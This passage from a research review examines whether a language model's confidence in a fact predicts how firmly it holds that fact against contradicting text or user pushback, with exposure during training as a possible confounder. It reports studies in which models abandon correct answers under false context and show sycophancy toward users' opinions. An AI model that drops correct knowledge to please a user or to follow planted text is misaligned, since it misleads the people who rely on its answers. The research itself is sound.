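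Timing also mattered. The model learned the largest share of facts in the last 20,000 steps, even though its learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, was then at its lowest. Learning peaked in different intervals for facts about countries and facts about religions. Two facts with the same total count may therefore have quite different histories. If confidence predicts stability among such facts, it may reflect when the model learned them, which is no more evidence of belief than reflecting how often the model saw them.

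The same count can also mean different things in different models. In LMEnt, larger models did better than smaller ones on facts with at least 100 shared chunks, but hardly better on rarer facts. Most released models are also trained further after pretraining, and a pretraining count doesn't include that later training. Nishida and colleagues avoided this problem for OLMo 2 by testing the checkpoints from the end of its first training stage, before the developers switched to another mixture of text.

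### Inferring exposure when the training data are secret

For models whose developers publish the weights but not the training text, Merullo and colleagues tried to work backward from a model's activations. Their method relies on linear representations. When a model completes "Miles Davis plays the", it turns a set of numbers representing Miles Davis, s, into a set from which it predicts "trumpet", o. The real computation is complicated, but for some relations a single linear formula approximates it for nearly every subject:

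o ≈ Ws + b

For each of eight examples of the relation, the researchers compute a matrix J that describes how small changes in s change o. W is the average of J over the eight examples, and the vector b is the average of o − Js.

Two scores measure how well the formula works. Faithfulness is the share of subjects for which the formula gives the same answer as the model. Causality is the share for which researchers can use the formula to edit s and change the model's answer to one they chose, such as making the model say that Miles Davis plays the guitar. In the OLMo models, causality correlated at 0.82 with the average number of times a relation's subjects and answers appeared together, compared with 0.66 for subjects alone and 0.59 for answers alone. In OLMo-7B, causality was nearly perfect once the average pair had appeared together about 1,000 times, whether that happened early or late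 in training. The smaller OLMo-1B needed about 4,000.

These correlations compare whole relations, such as countries and their largest cities, not individual facts. The advantage of joint counts may not hold generally. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* reports rank correlations with faithfulness of 0.57 for answer counts, 0.46 for joint counts and 0.14 for subject counts in the later OLMo 3 7B. The model and the score both differ from those in the earlier result, so the two results don't contradict each other, but it is still unclear which count matters most.

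Merullo and colleagues then trained a random forest, a predictor that averages many decision trees, to estimate counts from these linear scores. They tested it on relations left out of its training data and counted a prediction as correct if it was within a factor of ten of the true count, so a prediction of 1,000 was correct for any count from 100 to 10,000. Within OLMo-7B, about 70% of the predictions for single answers were correct, and the typical error was a factor of about eight. The typical error was a factor of about 67 when the predictor used only the probability of the correct answer and the model's accuracy, without the linear scores.

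The team also trained the predictor on one model and tested it on another with a different training corpus, after adjusting for the total amount of text used to train each. The table gives the percentage of predictions within a factor of ten.

| Count to predict | Trained on | Tested on | Linear scores | Answer probability and accuracy | Always guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | OLMo | GPT-J | 65% | 42% | 31% |
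| Answer alone | GPT-J | OLMo | 49% | 41% | 41% |
| Subject with answer | OLMo | GPT-J | 76% | 66% | 57% |
| Subject with answer | GPT-J | OLMo | 68% | 60% | 67% |

The method transfers best from OLMo to GPT-J, and when it predicts counts for answers alone. Measuring exposure to a fact requires the joint count, and for that count the linear scores beat a constant guess by only one percentage point in one direction. They lead by 19 points in the other direction, but the reported uncertainties are 12 and 15 points, so that lead is less certain than it looks. Merullo and colleagues describe the joint predictions as barely better than the baseline.

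Individual estimates can be far off. The string "Princess Diana" appears 27,094 times in GPT-J's training data. The predictor estimated 5,826 when the question was about Prince William's mother and 131 when it was about Prince Harry's. An earlier version of the work, *The Mutual Relationship between Corpus Frequency and Linear Representations in Language Models*, called the signal "weak but significant", which seems fair for single facts.

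Using such an estimate to adjust for exposure has a more serious problem. In the tests within OLMo, the full set of inputs included the probability of the correct answer, because models tend to be more confident about frequent terms. Answer probability is also a standard confidence measure, so adjusting for this estimate would partly adjust confidence for itself. In the earlier invented example, confidence correlates with exposure at 0.6, stability correlates with exposure at 0.5, and confidence and stability correlate at 0.50. Adjusting for true exposure leaves a partial correlation of 0.29. Suppose the researcher instead adjusts for an estimate that mixes exposure and confidence equally, with both on the same scale. This estimate correlates with confidence at 0.89 and with stability at 0.56. The product of those figures is 0.50, so the partial correlation is zero, and the researcher would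 wrongly conclude that confidence adds nothing to exposure in predicting stability.

Leaving out answer probability doesn't solve the problem, because the linear scores also rise with the model's accuracy. The most useful input for predicting answer counts was a strict form of causality, which measures how often an edit to the activations makes the chosen answer the model's top prediction. That is close to a stability test, so an exposure estimate built on it may already partly measure the resistance to change that the researcher wants to explain. An entity-linked count from Wikipedia is an imperfect guide to what a closed model was trained on, but its errors don't come from the model's own confidence.

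## Popularity and resistance to contradicting text

Exposure can confound the correlation between confidence and stability only if it predicts both. The easiest way to check whether it predicts stability is to contradict the model in the prompt, which works even on closed models. The experiment with the two films, from a May 2026 preprint by the independent researcher Jeripity Venkata, did this with 450 PopQA questions, divided into three equal groups by the subject's monthly page views: 27 to 373, 379 to 2,864, and 2,893 to 492,490.

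### Before and after the model commits to an answer

In one version of the test, each model was given only the false sentence and the question. In another, the conversation already contained the model's own answer, followed by a message that a new source contradicted it. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model adopted the false answer, for the thirds with the fewest and most page views. The last column gives the slope of a logistic regression on log page views for the second version.

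| Model | Sentence alone, obscure | Sentence alone, famous | After committing, obscure | After committing, famous | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 71.7 | −0.39 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 94.6 | 71.0 | −0.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7 | 97.3 | 96.0 | 94.5 | −0.50 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3 | 94.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 | −0.38 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7 | 72.0 | 84.6 | 53.8 | −0.45 |

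A logistic slope describes a change in odds, the probability of switching divided by the probability of not switching. A slope of −0.39 multiplies the odds by e^(−0.39), or about 0.68, each time page views grow by a factor of 2.72 (one unit of natural logarithm), and by about 0.41 each time they grow tenfold. Claude's 95.3% chance of switching on obscure subjects is odds of about 20 to 1. A subject with ten times the page views would have odds of about 8 to 1, an 89% chance of switching, and one with a hundred times the page views about 3.3 to 1, or 77%. The effect is substantial over the range of PopQA but small between two subjects of similar fame.

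Gemini has the steepest slope but almost no difference between the outer groups. The 95% interval for its slope runs from −0.90 to −0.10, and the trend is no longer significant when hedges and other answers count as a third outcome. Jeripity Venkata therefore treats Gemini's trend as only suggestive. The trend in the other four models holds however those responses are counted.

When the false sentence came alone, popularity made almost no difference for any model except Llama. The other models accepted nearly every false sentence, which left hardly any variation for popularity or a confidence measure to explain. The result therefore doesn't show that they held famous and obscure facts equally firmly. A third version of the test reminded the model of its earlier answer within a single message ("You said ..."). GPT-5.5 still switched on 99.3% of obscure questions and 98.7% of famous ones, while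 Llama switched on 82.0% of obscure questions and 52.7% of famous ones.

The resistance returned when Jeripity Venkata told the models, on 100 of the questions, to answer from their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. Claude then gave the false answer on 4 of 34 obscure questions and none of 33 famous ones. Gemini, which had barely resisted after committing, gave it on 4 and 1, and DeepSeek on 26 and 13. For Claude and Gemini, the gap between obscure and famous is only a few questions, but the low totals show that both models could have kept most of their answers in the earlier tests. How well exposure predicts stability therefore depends on whether the prompt encourages the model to use what it learned in training.

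### Wrong answers and implausible rivals

Jeripity Venkata attributes the trend to "parametric certainty", but this refers to page views rather than measured confidence. The models also got many of the questions wrong at the start, from 38% for GPT-5.5 to 60% for DeepSeek. A model that guesses a director and then accepts another name has not given up a fact it knew. If wrong answers are both easier to displace and more common for obscure subjects, they could produce a popularity trend even if popularity made no difference among known facts. In the single-message test, Llama adopted the false answer on 83.0% of the questions it had first got wrong and 56.6% of those it had got right.

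These figures also suggest that wrong answers explain only part of Llama's trend. If correctness alone determined whether Llama switched, and it had answered 30% of the obscure questions and 70% of the famous ones correctly (invented figures), it would have switched on 75.1% of the obscure questions and 64.5% of the famous ones, a gap of about 11 points. Even if it had got every obscure question wrong and every famous one right, the gap would have been 26.4 points. The actual gap in that test was 29.3 points, so popularity probably matters beyond correctness. In the other four models, the switch rates for right and wrong answers differed by less than five points. The paper doesn't give the same breakdown for the test in which models had committed to an answer, where the popularity trend is clearest.

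The false answers also differ in plausibility. The experiment drew each one at random from answers to the same kind of question, so one named John Farrow as the director of *Breaking Bad*, a television series that began in 2008, decades after his death. Another named an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of the American senator Rand Paul. Llama resisted 60 false sentences even when they came alone, and a minority of these were implausible in this way. Without those 60 questions, the association between popularity group and switching after commitment fell from 0.34 to 0.16 on Cramér's V, a scale from 0 to 1, but remained significant. That drop probably overstates the role of plausibility, because most of the 60 were questions that Llama had answered correctly.

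However, judging plausibility depends partly on exposure. A model can recognize that Farrow is an impossible answer only if it has learned when he died and when the series was made, and it is more likely to have learned such facts about famous subjects. If Llama rejected his name for that reason, its resistance would be more like belief than if it had merely seen the director's name many times. The experiment can't show whether Llama did this.

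Jeripity Venkata pooled all five models in one regression to compare popularity with how often editors had revised the subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts. The number of revisions predicted nothing, and the slope for popularity was −0.92, about twice that of a typical single model. Adding an unrelated predictor shouldn't double a slope, so this probably isn't evidence of a much stronger effect. A change from natural to base-10 logarithms would explain the difference, since −0.92 per factor of ten is −0.40 per unit of natural log, close to the average of the five separate slopes.

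The paper doesn't state the base of its logarithms, but the separate slopes cannot be in base 10. Between the outer groups, Claude's odds of switching fell by a factor of eight. At a slope of −0.39 per unit, that takes about 5.3 units, which is a 200-fold difference in page views in natural logarithms but about 200,000-fold in base 10. The most viewed subject in the sample had only about 18,000 times the page views of the least viewed. The pooled slope is best read as the same effect in different units until the author confirms the calculation.

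### The rival answer has a frequency of its own

Page views measure the popularity of a fact's subject, but not of the answer meant to replace the original. With LMEnt, Gottesman and colleagues could count how often each appeared in the training text. For each PopQA question that their largest model had answered correctly at one or more checkpoints, they found up to 50 counterfactual answers of the right type that had appeared with the subject in the training text. They then stated the false fact and had the model complete the same sentence, as in "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is". The edit succeeded if the model continued with "Rome".

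The team grouped the edits by how many training steps had contained the subject with its original answer (France and Paris) and with the rival answer (France and Rome), counting 1 to 10 steps as low frequency and 100 or more as high. The frequency of the original pair mattered most, and edits succeeded more often when it was low. The model was also less likely to adopt a rival answer it had often seen with the subject.

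The Bayesian agent of Hase and colleagues would do the opposite. If it had already read 100 sentences naming Nutter as the director, it would need fewer new ones to prefer him. LMEnt, however, counts the passages in which two entities appear together, and very few passages containing France and Rome call Rome the French capital. Many may have taught the model what Rome is and how it relates to France. The false sentence would then conflict with that knowledge as well as with the fact that Paris is the capital. A false sentence about an unfamiliar pair would conflict with less of what the model has learned. This explanation fits the result, but Gottesman and colleagues did not test it.

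An earlier experiment on capitals suggests the same. According to *Memory vs. Context?*, Yu and colleagues (2023) contradicted models with sentences such as "The capital of Poland is London", where the false answer is familiar as the capital of another country. The models kept the memorized capital more often when either the country or the false capital was a frequent name.

For a study of confidence, the rival answer's frequency can matter as much as the fact's own, even though it had a smaller effect on editing. A frequent rival might lower confidence in the original answer by taking some of its probability, and also be harder to install as a replacement. Confidence would then fall as stability rose, and matching facts only on their own exposure could hide a real association between the two. Page views don't separate the two frequencies, because a much-discussed subject appears more often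 both with its true answer and with many other names. Jeripity Venkata's random false answers partly avoid this problem, but they include pairs as unlikely as Rand Paul and an Assyrian king.

The frequency effect developed during training. At the first checkpoint, after 10,000 steps, edits succeeded 58% to 78% of the time, depending on the two frequencies. After roughly one pass through the text, the model's strong associations had become hard to edit. For weaker ones, the success rate fell after the first pass, recovered somewhat in the middle of training and fell again at the end. Facts that the model alternately got right and wrong at the later checkpoints were also easier to edit in the finished model. Some facts are apparently unstable both during training and when contradicted, though frequency may contribute to both.

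This is still observational evidence, since nobody assigned the frequencies at random. The model only had to be right at one or more checkpoints, so at another checkpoint it might have accepted "Rome" without having known "Paris". Repeating the opening of the false sentence also makes a one-billion-parameter model with no instruction training more likely to copy what it has just read. The comparison between rare and frequent pairs is more informative here than the absolute success rates.

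### Models that show no frequency effect

*Memory vs. Context?* repeated the capitals experiment in 2026 on 31 models, with 47,299 prompts about 218 countries. In 17 of the models, the rate of keeping the memorized capital had a rank correlation of at least 0.3 with the word frequency of the country's name, and was at least five points higher for the most frequent tenth of countries than for the least frequent tenth. Most of the older Pythia and GPT-2 models met both conditions. The correlation was near zero in Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested, and the effect was also absent in Qwen3-14B.

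The paper offers two explanations. The Qwen3 models trained on about 36 trillion tokens, compared with 300 billion for Pythia, so they may have seen even the rarest country often enough to store its capital securely. In that case, the frequency effect would be a sign of insufficient training. Alternatively, general word frequency may be a poor guide to word frequency in Qwen3's training text, which is undisclosed.

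The first explanation may be right for capitals, but it probably does not hold for all facts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are much newer than Pythia, but they still gave up obscure PopQA answers more readily than famous ones. Capitals are a narrow sample of facts, and even the least-mentioned country is likely to be better documented than an obscure film.

The prompt may also matter here. The capitals test gives the false sentence alone, and in that condition popularity made little difference to four of Jeripity Venkata's five models. In Qwen3-14B, changing only the wording of the question moved the rate of memorized answers by as much as 95 points, which means the rate was 5% or less with one wording and 95% or more with the other. If the capitals test produced a rate that low or that high, there was little variation for frequency to predict.

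### A score for susceptibility to context

Counting switched answers misses changes in probability that stop short of a switch. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, proposed a susceptibility score that includes them. For a fixed question about one entity, let A be the model's answer and C a text drawn at random from a set of contexts and placed before the question. The score is

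susceptibility = H(A) − H(A | C)

H is entropy, which is zero when one answer has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads over more answers. H(A) is the entropy of the answer probabilities after averaging them over all contexts, and H(A | C) is the average of the entropies computed separately for each context. H(A) minus H(A | C) measures how much the answer depends on the context.

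Suppose there are two equally likely contexts and two possible directors of *Supercock*. If one context gives Trikonis a probability of 0.9 and the other gives him 0.1, his average probability is 0.5. H(A) is then 0.69, H(A | C) is 0.33, and the susceptibility is about 0.37 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms). For *The Dark Knight*, the two contexts might give Nolan probabilities of 0.99 and 0.90, so the susceptibility would be only about 0.02 nats. These probabilities are invented.

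To test whether familiarity lowers susceptibility, the team tried 122 kinds of question, such as a country's official language, with 50 real and 50 invented entities each. GPT-4 generated the invented entities, such as a person called Udo König, and the team removed any that appeared in the training data. In Pythia-6.9b, real entities had significantly lower susceptibility for 73 of the 122 kinds when the question was open-ended and 61 when it was yes-or-no. The difference generally grew with model size, and the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, showed none. These results are from 2024, and the models tested were small even by that year's standards.

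The comparison does not isolate exposure to a fact, because a real entity differs from Udo König in having a familiar name and a true answer, as well as in how often the name and answer appeared together. Du and colleagues therefore counted how often each entity appeared within 50 words of its answer in about a third of Pythia's training text. These counts had a rank correlation of −0.23 with susceptibility. Frequent pairs rarely had high susceptibility scores, while rare pairs had both high and low ones, so low exposure seems to allow instability but not guarantee it.

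Susceptibility also measures resistance to contradiction only loosely. Of the 600 contexts for each kind of question, only six mentioned any given entity, and two of those six were negations ("The capital of ... is not ..."). Suppose a model was certain of the true answer after the 594 other contexts and certain of the same false answer after all six that mentioned the entity. Its susceptibility would still be low, at just under 0.06 nats. A high score therefore mostly reflects answers that change after contexts about other entities.

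The score also depends partly on confidence, because it cannot exceed H(A). A model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer after almost any context has a low H(A), so its susceptibility must also be low. Since exposure tends to raise confidence, some of the correlation of −0.23 may come from how the score is built. A correlation between answer probability and this score would be even harder to interpret as evidence that confidence predicts stability.

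### Pushback without a document

Asking "Are you sure?" challenges a model's answer without supplying another, so the model cannot simply copy a name from the prompt. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites a study in which models changed 46% of their classifications after this question alone, averaged over ten models and seven tasks. Benchmarks of such pushback vary its timing, its strength or the number of rounds before the model concedes, but there is little evidence on how a fact's popularity affects whether the model changes its answer.

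The closest evidence comes from *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), which compared sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's opinion, across topics. The average rate was 23.6% for questions about people and 24.6% for arts and entertainment, compared with 14.9% for geography and 12.9% for history. The pattern remained among questions of equal difficulty. The paper suggests that models hold knowledge about particular people, works and events less firmly.

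Popularity might explain part of this difference, since many questions about people and works concern obscure ones, but topic is a very indirect measure of exposure. The models were also more likely to accept a user's *correct* opinion on these topics, with a correction rate of 60.9% for people compared with 53.9% for geography. That would fit weakly stored answers, which a user's opinion can displace whether it is right or wrong.

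*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) gives some reason to expect the page-view results to carry over to pushback from users. It found that models also move toward answers attributed to sources other than the user, and do so more often when the source is described as more accurate. When the user and an outside source backed different wrong answers, models sided with the outside source more often. The paper concludes that giving way to a user on facts is probably part of a general tendency to absorb information from the prompt. But this applies most clearly when the user proposes an answer. "Are you sure?" doesn't propose one, so asking it after each of the 450 PopQA questions would show whether models still hold more firmly to answers about popular subjects when they are given no alternative.

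## Studies that record confidence and popularity together

If confidence predicts stability only because well-known facts score high on both, confidence should not predict stability among equally well-known facts. Checking this requires measuring confidence, popularity and stability on the same questions, and few studies have done so. The closest is the experiment in which Jeripity Venkata had eight models rate their confidence from 1 to 5 on 200 PopQA questions. Half the questions were about the subjects with the most page views and half were about those with the fewest.

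### Confidence among obscure facts

Over all 200 questions, the ratings had a rank correlation of 0.305 with page views. This came almost entirely from the difference between the two groups. Among the obscure subjects alone, the correlation was −0.005.

The ratings nevertheless predicted on which obscure questions the model would end up giving the false answer. In a logistic regression on the conversations that already contained the model's own answer, confidence had a coefficient of −0.475 (p < 0.001), so each extra point multiplied the odds of adopting the false answer by about 0.62. A model with an 80% chance of adopting it at a rating of 3 would have a 61% chance at a rating of 5. Page views had a coefficient of 0.383, which would mean the model resisted less on better-known subjects, but it was not significant (p = 0.27). Among famous subjects, confidence and page views each predicted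 the outcome.

Confidence predicts resistance here and popularity doesn't, but this may not mean that confidence adds information beyond exposure. Page views are a poor measure of exposure when they are low. The typical obscure subject had only about 100 a month, and a film whose page gets 180 visits may not have its director named in many more documents than one whose page gets 60. The p-value also implies a 95% interval for the page-view coefficient of about −0.30 to 1.06, which is too wide to rule out an effect.

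The ratings may contain information about exposure that page views miss. Within the obscure group, they were slightly higher for facts the model had answered correctly before the contradiction (r = 0.134, or about 2% of the variation). Since knowing a fact depends partly on exposure to it, a rating that reflects this knowledge could measure exposure better than page views do. In that case, the regression would give the same result even if the separate-effects account were true.

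### What the experiment counted as resistance

A response counted as resistance only if the final answer was correct. If a model first names the wrong director for *Supercock*, reads that the director was David Nutter, and then repeats its own wrong answer, the response is classed as "neither", along with hedges and new guesses, even though the model held firm. The main analysis left out this category.

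This rule can make confidence appear to predict resistance when it only predicts knowledge. For example, a model might know the answers to 30 of 100 obscure questions and guess the other 70, rating every known answer 4 and every guess 2. After the contradiction, it gives up 15 of the known answers and 50 of the guesses. The 20 guesses it keeps are wrong, so they drop out of the analysis. The 15 cases of resistance then have an average rating of 4, while the 65 answers it gave up average about 2.5. Confidence seems to predict resistance strongly, but the model gave every fact it knew the same rating, so the ratings can't predict which of those facts it would keep.

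On obscure questions, the average confidence rating was 2.98 when a model adopted the false answer, 3.70 for "neither" responses and 4.42 when it resisted. Jeripity Venkata takes this order as a sign that leaving out the "neither" responses did no harm. But those responses include both firmly repeated wrong answers and hedges, so their average can't show how confidence relates to holding firm. A better check would use only questions the model had first answered correctly. Jeripity Venkata recorded initial correctness for 87.5% of the data, so this analysis should be possible.

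Each model also rated its confidence only after reasoning in writing about the contradiction. A model that had just accepted Nutter in that reasoning might well give a low rating because it had only one source for the name. The regression would then show only that models report lower confidence when they accept the contradicting claim.

Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers about Tsutomu Seki, a Japanese amateur astronomer, show how little a confidence rating can reveal about how firmly a model holds a fact. The false source called him a politician. In the conversation that contained its earlier answer, Claude recalled the comet he had helped discover and his work as a guitar teacher, but suggested that there might be another Tsutomu Seki and accepted "politician" with a confidence of 4. Instructing Claude to use its own knowledge made it reject "politician", though it recalled the same facts and again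 gave a confidence of 4.

### Claude's apparent reversal

Across all prompts and questions, the correlation between confidence and adopting the false answer was between −0.156 and −0.230 in six of the eight models. It was close to zero for the two versions of Claude, one with extended reasoning and one without. Jeripity Venkata attributes this to the relationship reversing between prompts. When told to use its own knowledge, Claude often followed the document anyway, with high confidence, and this cancelled out the usual negative correlation in the other conversations.

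The figures do not clearly support a reversal. On the obscure questions, Claude's correlation was −0.587 for the own-knowledge and conversational prompts combined, and the paper gives no separate figure for the own-knowledge prompt. The pooled figures add the famous questions and a third prompt, which told models to answer only from the document. With that prompt, models adopted the false answer 97.8% of the time, and their ratings measured confidence in the document. Pooling weakened the correlation by similar amounts for Claude (from −0.587 to −0.022) and GPT-4o (from −0.726 to −0.227), so it may explain most of the apparent reversal.

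### Facts that change

Confidence and stability might also depend on whether the training text was consistent about a fact. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) describes DynamicQA, a dataset that Augenstein built with Sara Vera Marjanović and others in 2024. The dataset separates static facts, which have only one answer, from facts that change over time and facts that people dispute. The team expected the training text to contain conflicting answers for the last two kinds, and the model to be less certain of those facts.

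They measured this uncertainty with semantic entropy, a version of agreement among samples. They sampled several answers, grouped those that meant the same thing and computed the entropy across the groups. To measure persuasion, they adapted Du and colleagues' approach and estimated how far a contradicting text shifted the distribution of answers.

Surprisingly, the contradicting texts persuaded models more on static facts than on changeable ones. Changeability was the strongest and most consistent predictor of low persuasion across models, ahead of popularity. Augenstein gives no effect sizes and no separate result for semantic entropy. She calls for new measures of conflict within a model's memory, which may mean that semantic entropy predicted persuasion poorly.

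This result does not fit well with the idea that models weigh evidence, because the Bayesian agent of Hase and colleagues would be easier to persuade when its sources disagreed. But part of the result may come from measuring how far the model's probability shifts. Suppose a text raises a model's probability for the false answer to 90%, from 5% for a static fact and from 50% for a disputed one. The shifts are 85 and 40 points, although the model ends up equally convinced of the false answer in both cases. Exposure could also contribute, since a fact tends to make news each time it changes. In Jeripity Venkata's experiment with five models, by contrast, page views predicted resistance to persuasion and the number of Wikidata revisions did not. The two studies measured both persuasion and changeability differently, so it is not clear which result is more general.

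### Answers whose neighbors the model also knows

In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 995 questions that a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered correctly in all 30 samples, such as which Brazilian was vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012 (Marcelo Viana). After the model saw fake replies attributed to other AI systems, all giving the same wrong answer, its accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%.

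Perfect agreement therefore did not guarantee stability, but agreement also distinguishes poorly between very high answer probabilities. A model that gives an answer with a probability of 0.99 will give it 30 times out of 30 about 74% of the time, and one with a probability of 0.9999 will almost always do so. When both do, they get the same score, though the first is a hundred times more likely to give a different answer on any given try. Answer probability might still have separated the answers that survived from those that didn't.

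Xu and colleagues looked instead at whether the model knew related facts. Their score, Neighbor-Consistency Belief, is

NCB = p(target) × [p(neighbor 1) × p(neighbor 2) × … × p(neighbor m)]^(1/m)

where each p is the share of samples in which the model answers correctly. If a model always names Viana and answers four questions about him correctly in 100%, 90%, 80% and 40% of samples, the score is 1 × (1 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4)^(1/4), or about 0.73. One neighbor that the model never gets right brings the whole score to zero. The dataset has 2,000 target questions with about eight neighbors each. Some neighbors are yes-or-no questions about the correct answer or something that follows from it, and others ask the model to pick it out from similar options.

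The team took the answers with perfect agreement and compared the 35% with the highest NCB scores to the 35% with the lowest. The table gives the percentage of accuracy that each group lost after a single interfering message. In one test the message came from supposed AI peers, and in the other from a source such as a blog or a scientific journal. The last two columns show the results of repeating the source test with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The team did not run this version on the Thinking model.

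| Model | Peers, low NCB | Peers, high NCB | Source, low NCB | Source, high NCB | Source with reasoning, low NCB | Source with reasoning, high NCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 25.7 | 16.0 | 20.5 | 12.8 | 25.9 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 28.8 | 17.6 | 24.3 | 14.6 | 40.4 | 33.9 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 22.6 | 11.3 | 22.1 | 12.3 | n/a | n/a |
| OLMo-2-32B | 28.3 | 18.7 | 19.3 | 11.8 | 22.6 | 21.9 |

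Models kept answers with well-known neighbors more often in every comparison, though the difference almost disappeared for OLMo-2 in the source test with reasoning. The direction of this result is more reliable than the size of the losses. When all the peers gave the wrong answer in the main experiment, the same Qwen3 model was still 62% accurate on the low-scoring group and 81% accurate on the high-scoring one. Both figures are far above the 33.8% from the first test, and Xu and colleagues do not explain the gap.

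Xu and colleagues interpret a high score as a sign of structured belief and a low one as a sign that the model memorized an isolated fact. But a high score could also be a sign of exposure, because the neighbor questions are about the correct answer, and a model will tend to know more of them when that answer is a famous person or place. They asked DeepSeek-V3 to rate the popularity of each question from 1 to 10, and the median was about 7 in the high-scoring group and 4 in the low-scoring one. The high-scoring questions were also easier. They report these differences but do not adjust the survival rates for them.

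Popularity could plausibly explain the whole difference. In the peer test, the high-scoring group lost about 10 or 11 percentage points less than the low-scoring one. In four of the five models in Jeripity Venkata's experiment, the gap between famous and obscure questions was 21 to 31 points after the model had committed to an answer. The comparison is rough, because his gap includes questions the models got wrong at first, and a rating from DeepSeek measures popularity differently from a page-view count. Still, the effect of neighbors needs to be tested among facts of equal popularity before it can count as evidence of belief.

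In one of the team's case studies, a model always answered correctly that the Belfast and Moosehead Lake Railroad began in Belfast, a city in Waldo County, Maine, but answered "no" when asked whether Belfast was in Waldo County. The researchers then gave it a text stating that, according to verified records, Burnham Junction was in Waldo County, and the model changed its answer about the railroad to Burnham Junction. It may have done so because, given its mistake about Belfast, Burnham Junction fit the question better. If so, a related answer affected how the model responded to new information, as the belief-formation account predicts. But the model may have just copied the name that the text emphasized, and the team chose the example to illustrate its argument.

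Xu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 on 100 facts it had got wrong. Training on about 10,000 paraphrased questions and answers raised its accuracy on those facts to 92.4%, but its accuracy averaged only 30.9% across the two kinds of pressure. They then trained that model further to give the same answers after reading either related passages or unrelated web text. Its accuracy without pressure barely changed, at 93.0%, while its average under pressure rose to 60.6%. Two models can therefore recall the same facts about equally well but differ greatly in how well their answers hold up under pressure. However, the second model received extra training that explicitly rewarded it for ignoring what came before the question, so this comparison does not test the effect of neighbor knowledge at equal exposure.

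### Confidence that many models share

If confidence reflected how firmly a particular model held a fact, models should differ in which facts they are confident about. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models whether they could answer each question in six benchmarks, then compared the replies with how well the models actually performed. For one benchmark, SQuAD, they removed the Wikipedia passage that normally comes with each question, so the models had to rely on what they had learned in training.

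Some models say yes much more often than others, which would make a simple comparison of their replies misleading, so Moran and Whiting used tetrachoric correlation. This method assumes that each reply depends on whether a hidden score passes the model's own cut-off. Two models that rank the questions identically can correlate perfectly even if one says yes far more often. On SQuAD, a single shared ranking accounted for about 55% of the variation in the hidden scores. On the factual benchmarks, the models' rankings of question difficulty were mostly similar, but their cut-offs differed.

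When two models differed in confidence on a question, the difference barely predicted which was more likely to answer correctly. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the average across pairs of models was 0.037 for SQuAD, and the relationship disappeared among pairs with similar overall accuracy. The researchers also tried to predict whether a model would be right from how often it said yes in 20 repeated samples, and from the average reply of all the models. The average reply was the better predictor in six of seven tests. For Claude 3 Haiku on SQuAD, it ranked a correctly answered question above an incorrectly answered one 75.0% of the time, compared with 62.2% for Haiku's own replies. For GPT-4o the figures were 75.1% and 73.1%.

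Shared exposure is an obvious explanation for a shared ranking, since facts that are rare in one developer's training text tend to be rare in another's. The wording of the questions could also explain it. When Moran and Whiting left out questions on which nearly all the models agreed, the correlation between the shared confidence ranking and the shared performance ranking fell from 0.59 to 0.23. They suggest that confidence tracks surface features such as length and vocabulary. A confidence measure that depends on such features could agree across models without reflecting how often they saw each fact.

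However, a shared ranking doesn't rule out belief. Historians who have read the same books will be confident about the same dates, and their confidence can still reflect what they believe. But the result does make it less likely that a model's yes or no contains much information about how that model stores a fact. Moran and Whiting did not test resistance or measure popularity, and a single yes or no given before answering is a coarse measure. Answer probability or agreement among samples might contain more information specific to one model.

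Even those measures have a large component that is shared across models. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, took only the problems one model had solved and compared its confidence signals with the share of other models that got each problem wrong. On two sets of mathematics problems, the model's semantic entropy correlated with that share at 0.40 and 0.48, and its inconsistency across rewordings correlated at 0.42 and 0.55. Its average token entropy correlated at only about 0.15 and 0.13.

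Stability tests usually begin with correct answers, and the result from Bao and colleagues suggests that much of the shared signal remains after this selection. The result also means that another model's confidence could serve as a control. The evidence comes mostly from competition mathematics, where difficulty probably depends more on the reasoning a problem requires than on how often its answer appeared in training. For factual questions, the shared signal may be more closely related to exposure, but Bao and colleagues did not measure that.

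### Famous names among the options

Multiple-choice questions can separate an answer's popularity from its truth. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, wrote several versions of the same questions with different wrong options and scored each option's popularity by Wikipedia page views. In one example, DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose Marguerite of Valois over the correct but less famous answer, Marie de' Medici.

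Abdallah and colleagues measured confidence as the probability the model gave to the option it chose. Averaged across models, confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 whether that option had low, medium or high popularity, while accuracy fell from 45% for the least popular choices to 3% for the most popular. They interpret this as overconfidence in famous names, but most of the drop in accuracy follows from how they built the questions. Few correct answers were popular enough to fall in the top category, and the team had filled the options with famous wrong answers, so a model that chose a very popular option was almost certain to be wrong.

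The same problem affects their headline correlation of −0.89 between choosing a popular option and being correct. It comes from a version in which every wrong option is more popular than the right one, so even random guessing would produce a strong negative correlation. Comparing that version with one in which every wrong option is *less* popular is more informative. Llama-3-8B answered 45.5% of the MuSiQue questions (one of four source datasets) correctly in the first version and 44.9% in the second, and Qwen2.5-7B answered 42.0% and 41.8%. Popular wrong options did not hurt these models but did seem to hurt larger ones, since Claude 4.5 Sonnet's accuracy was 58.7% in the first version and 67.3% in the second, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 55.4% and 64.6%.

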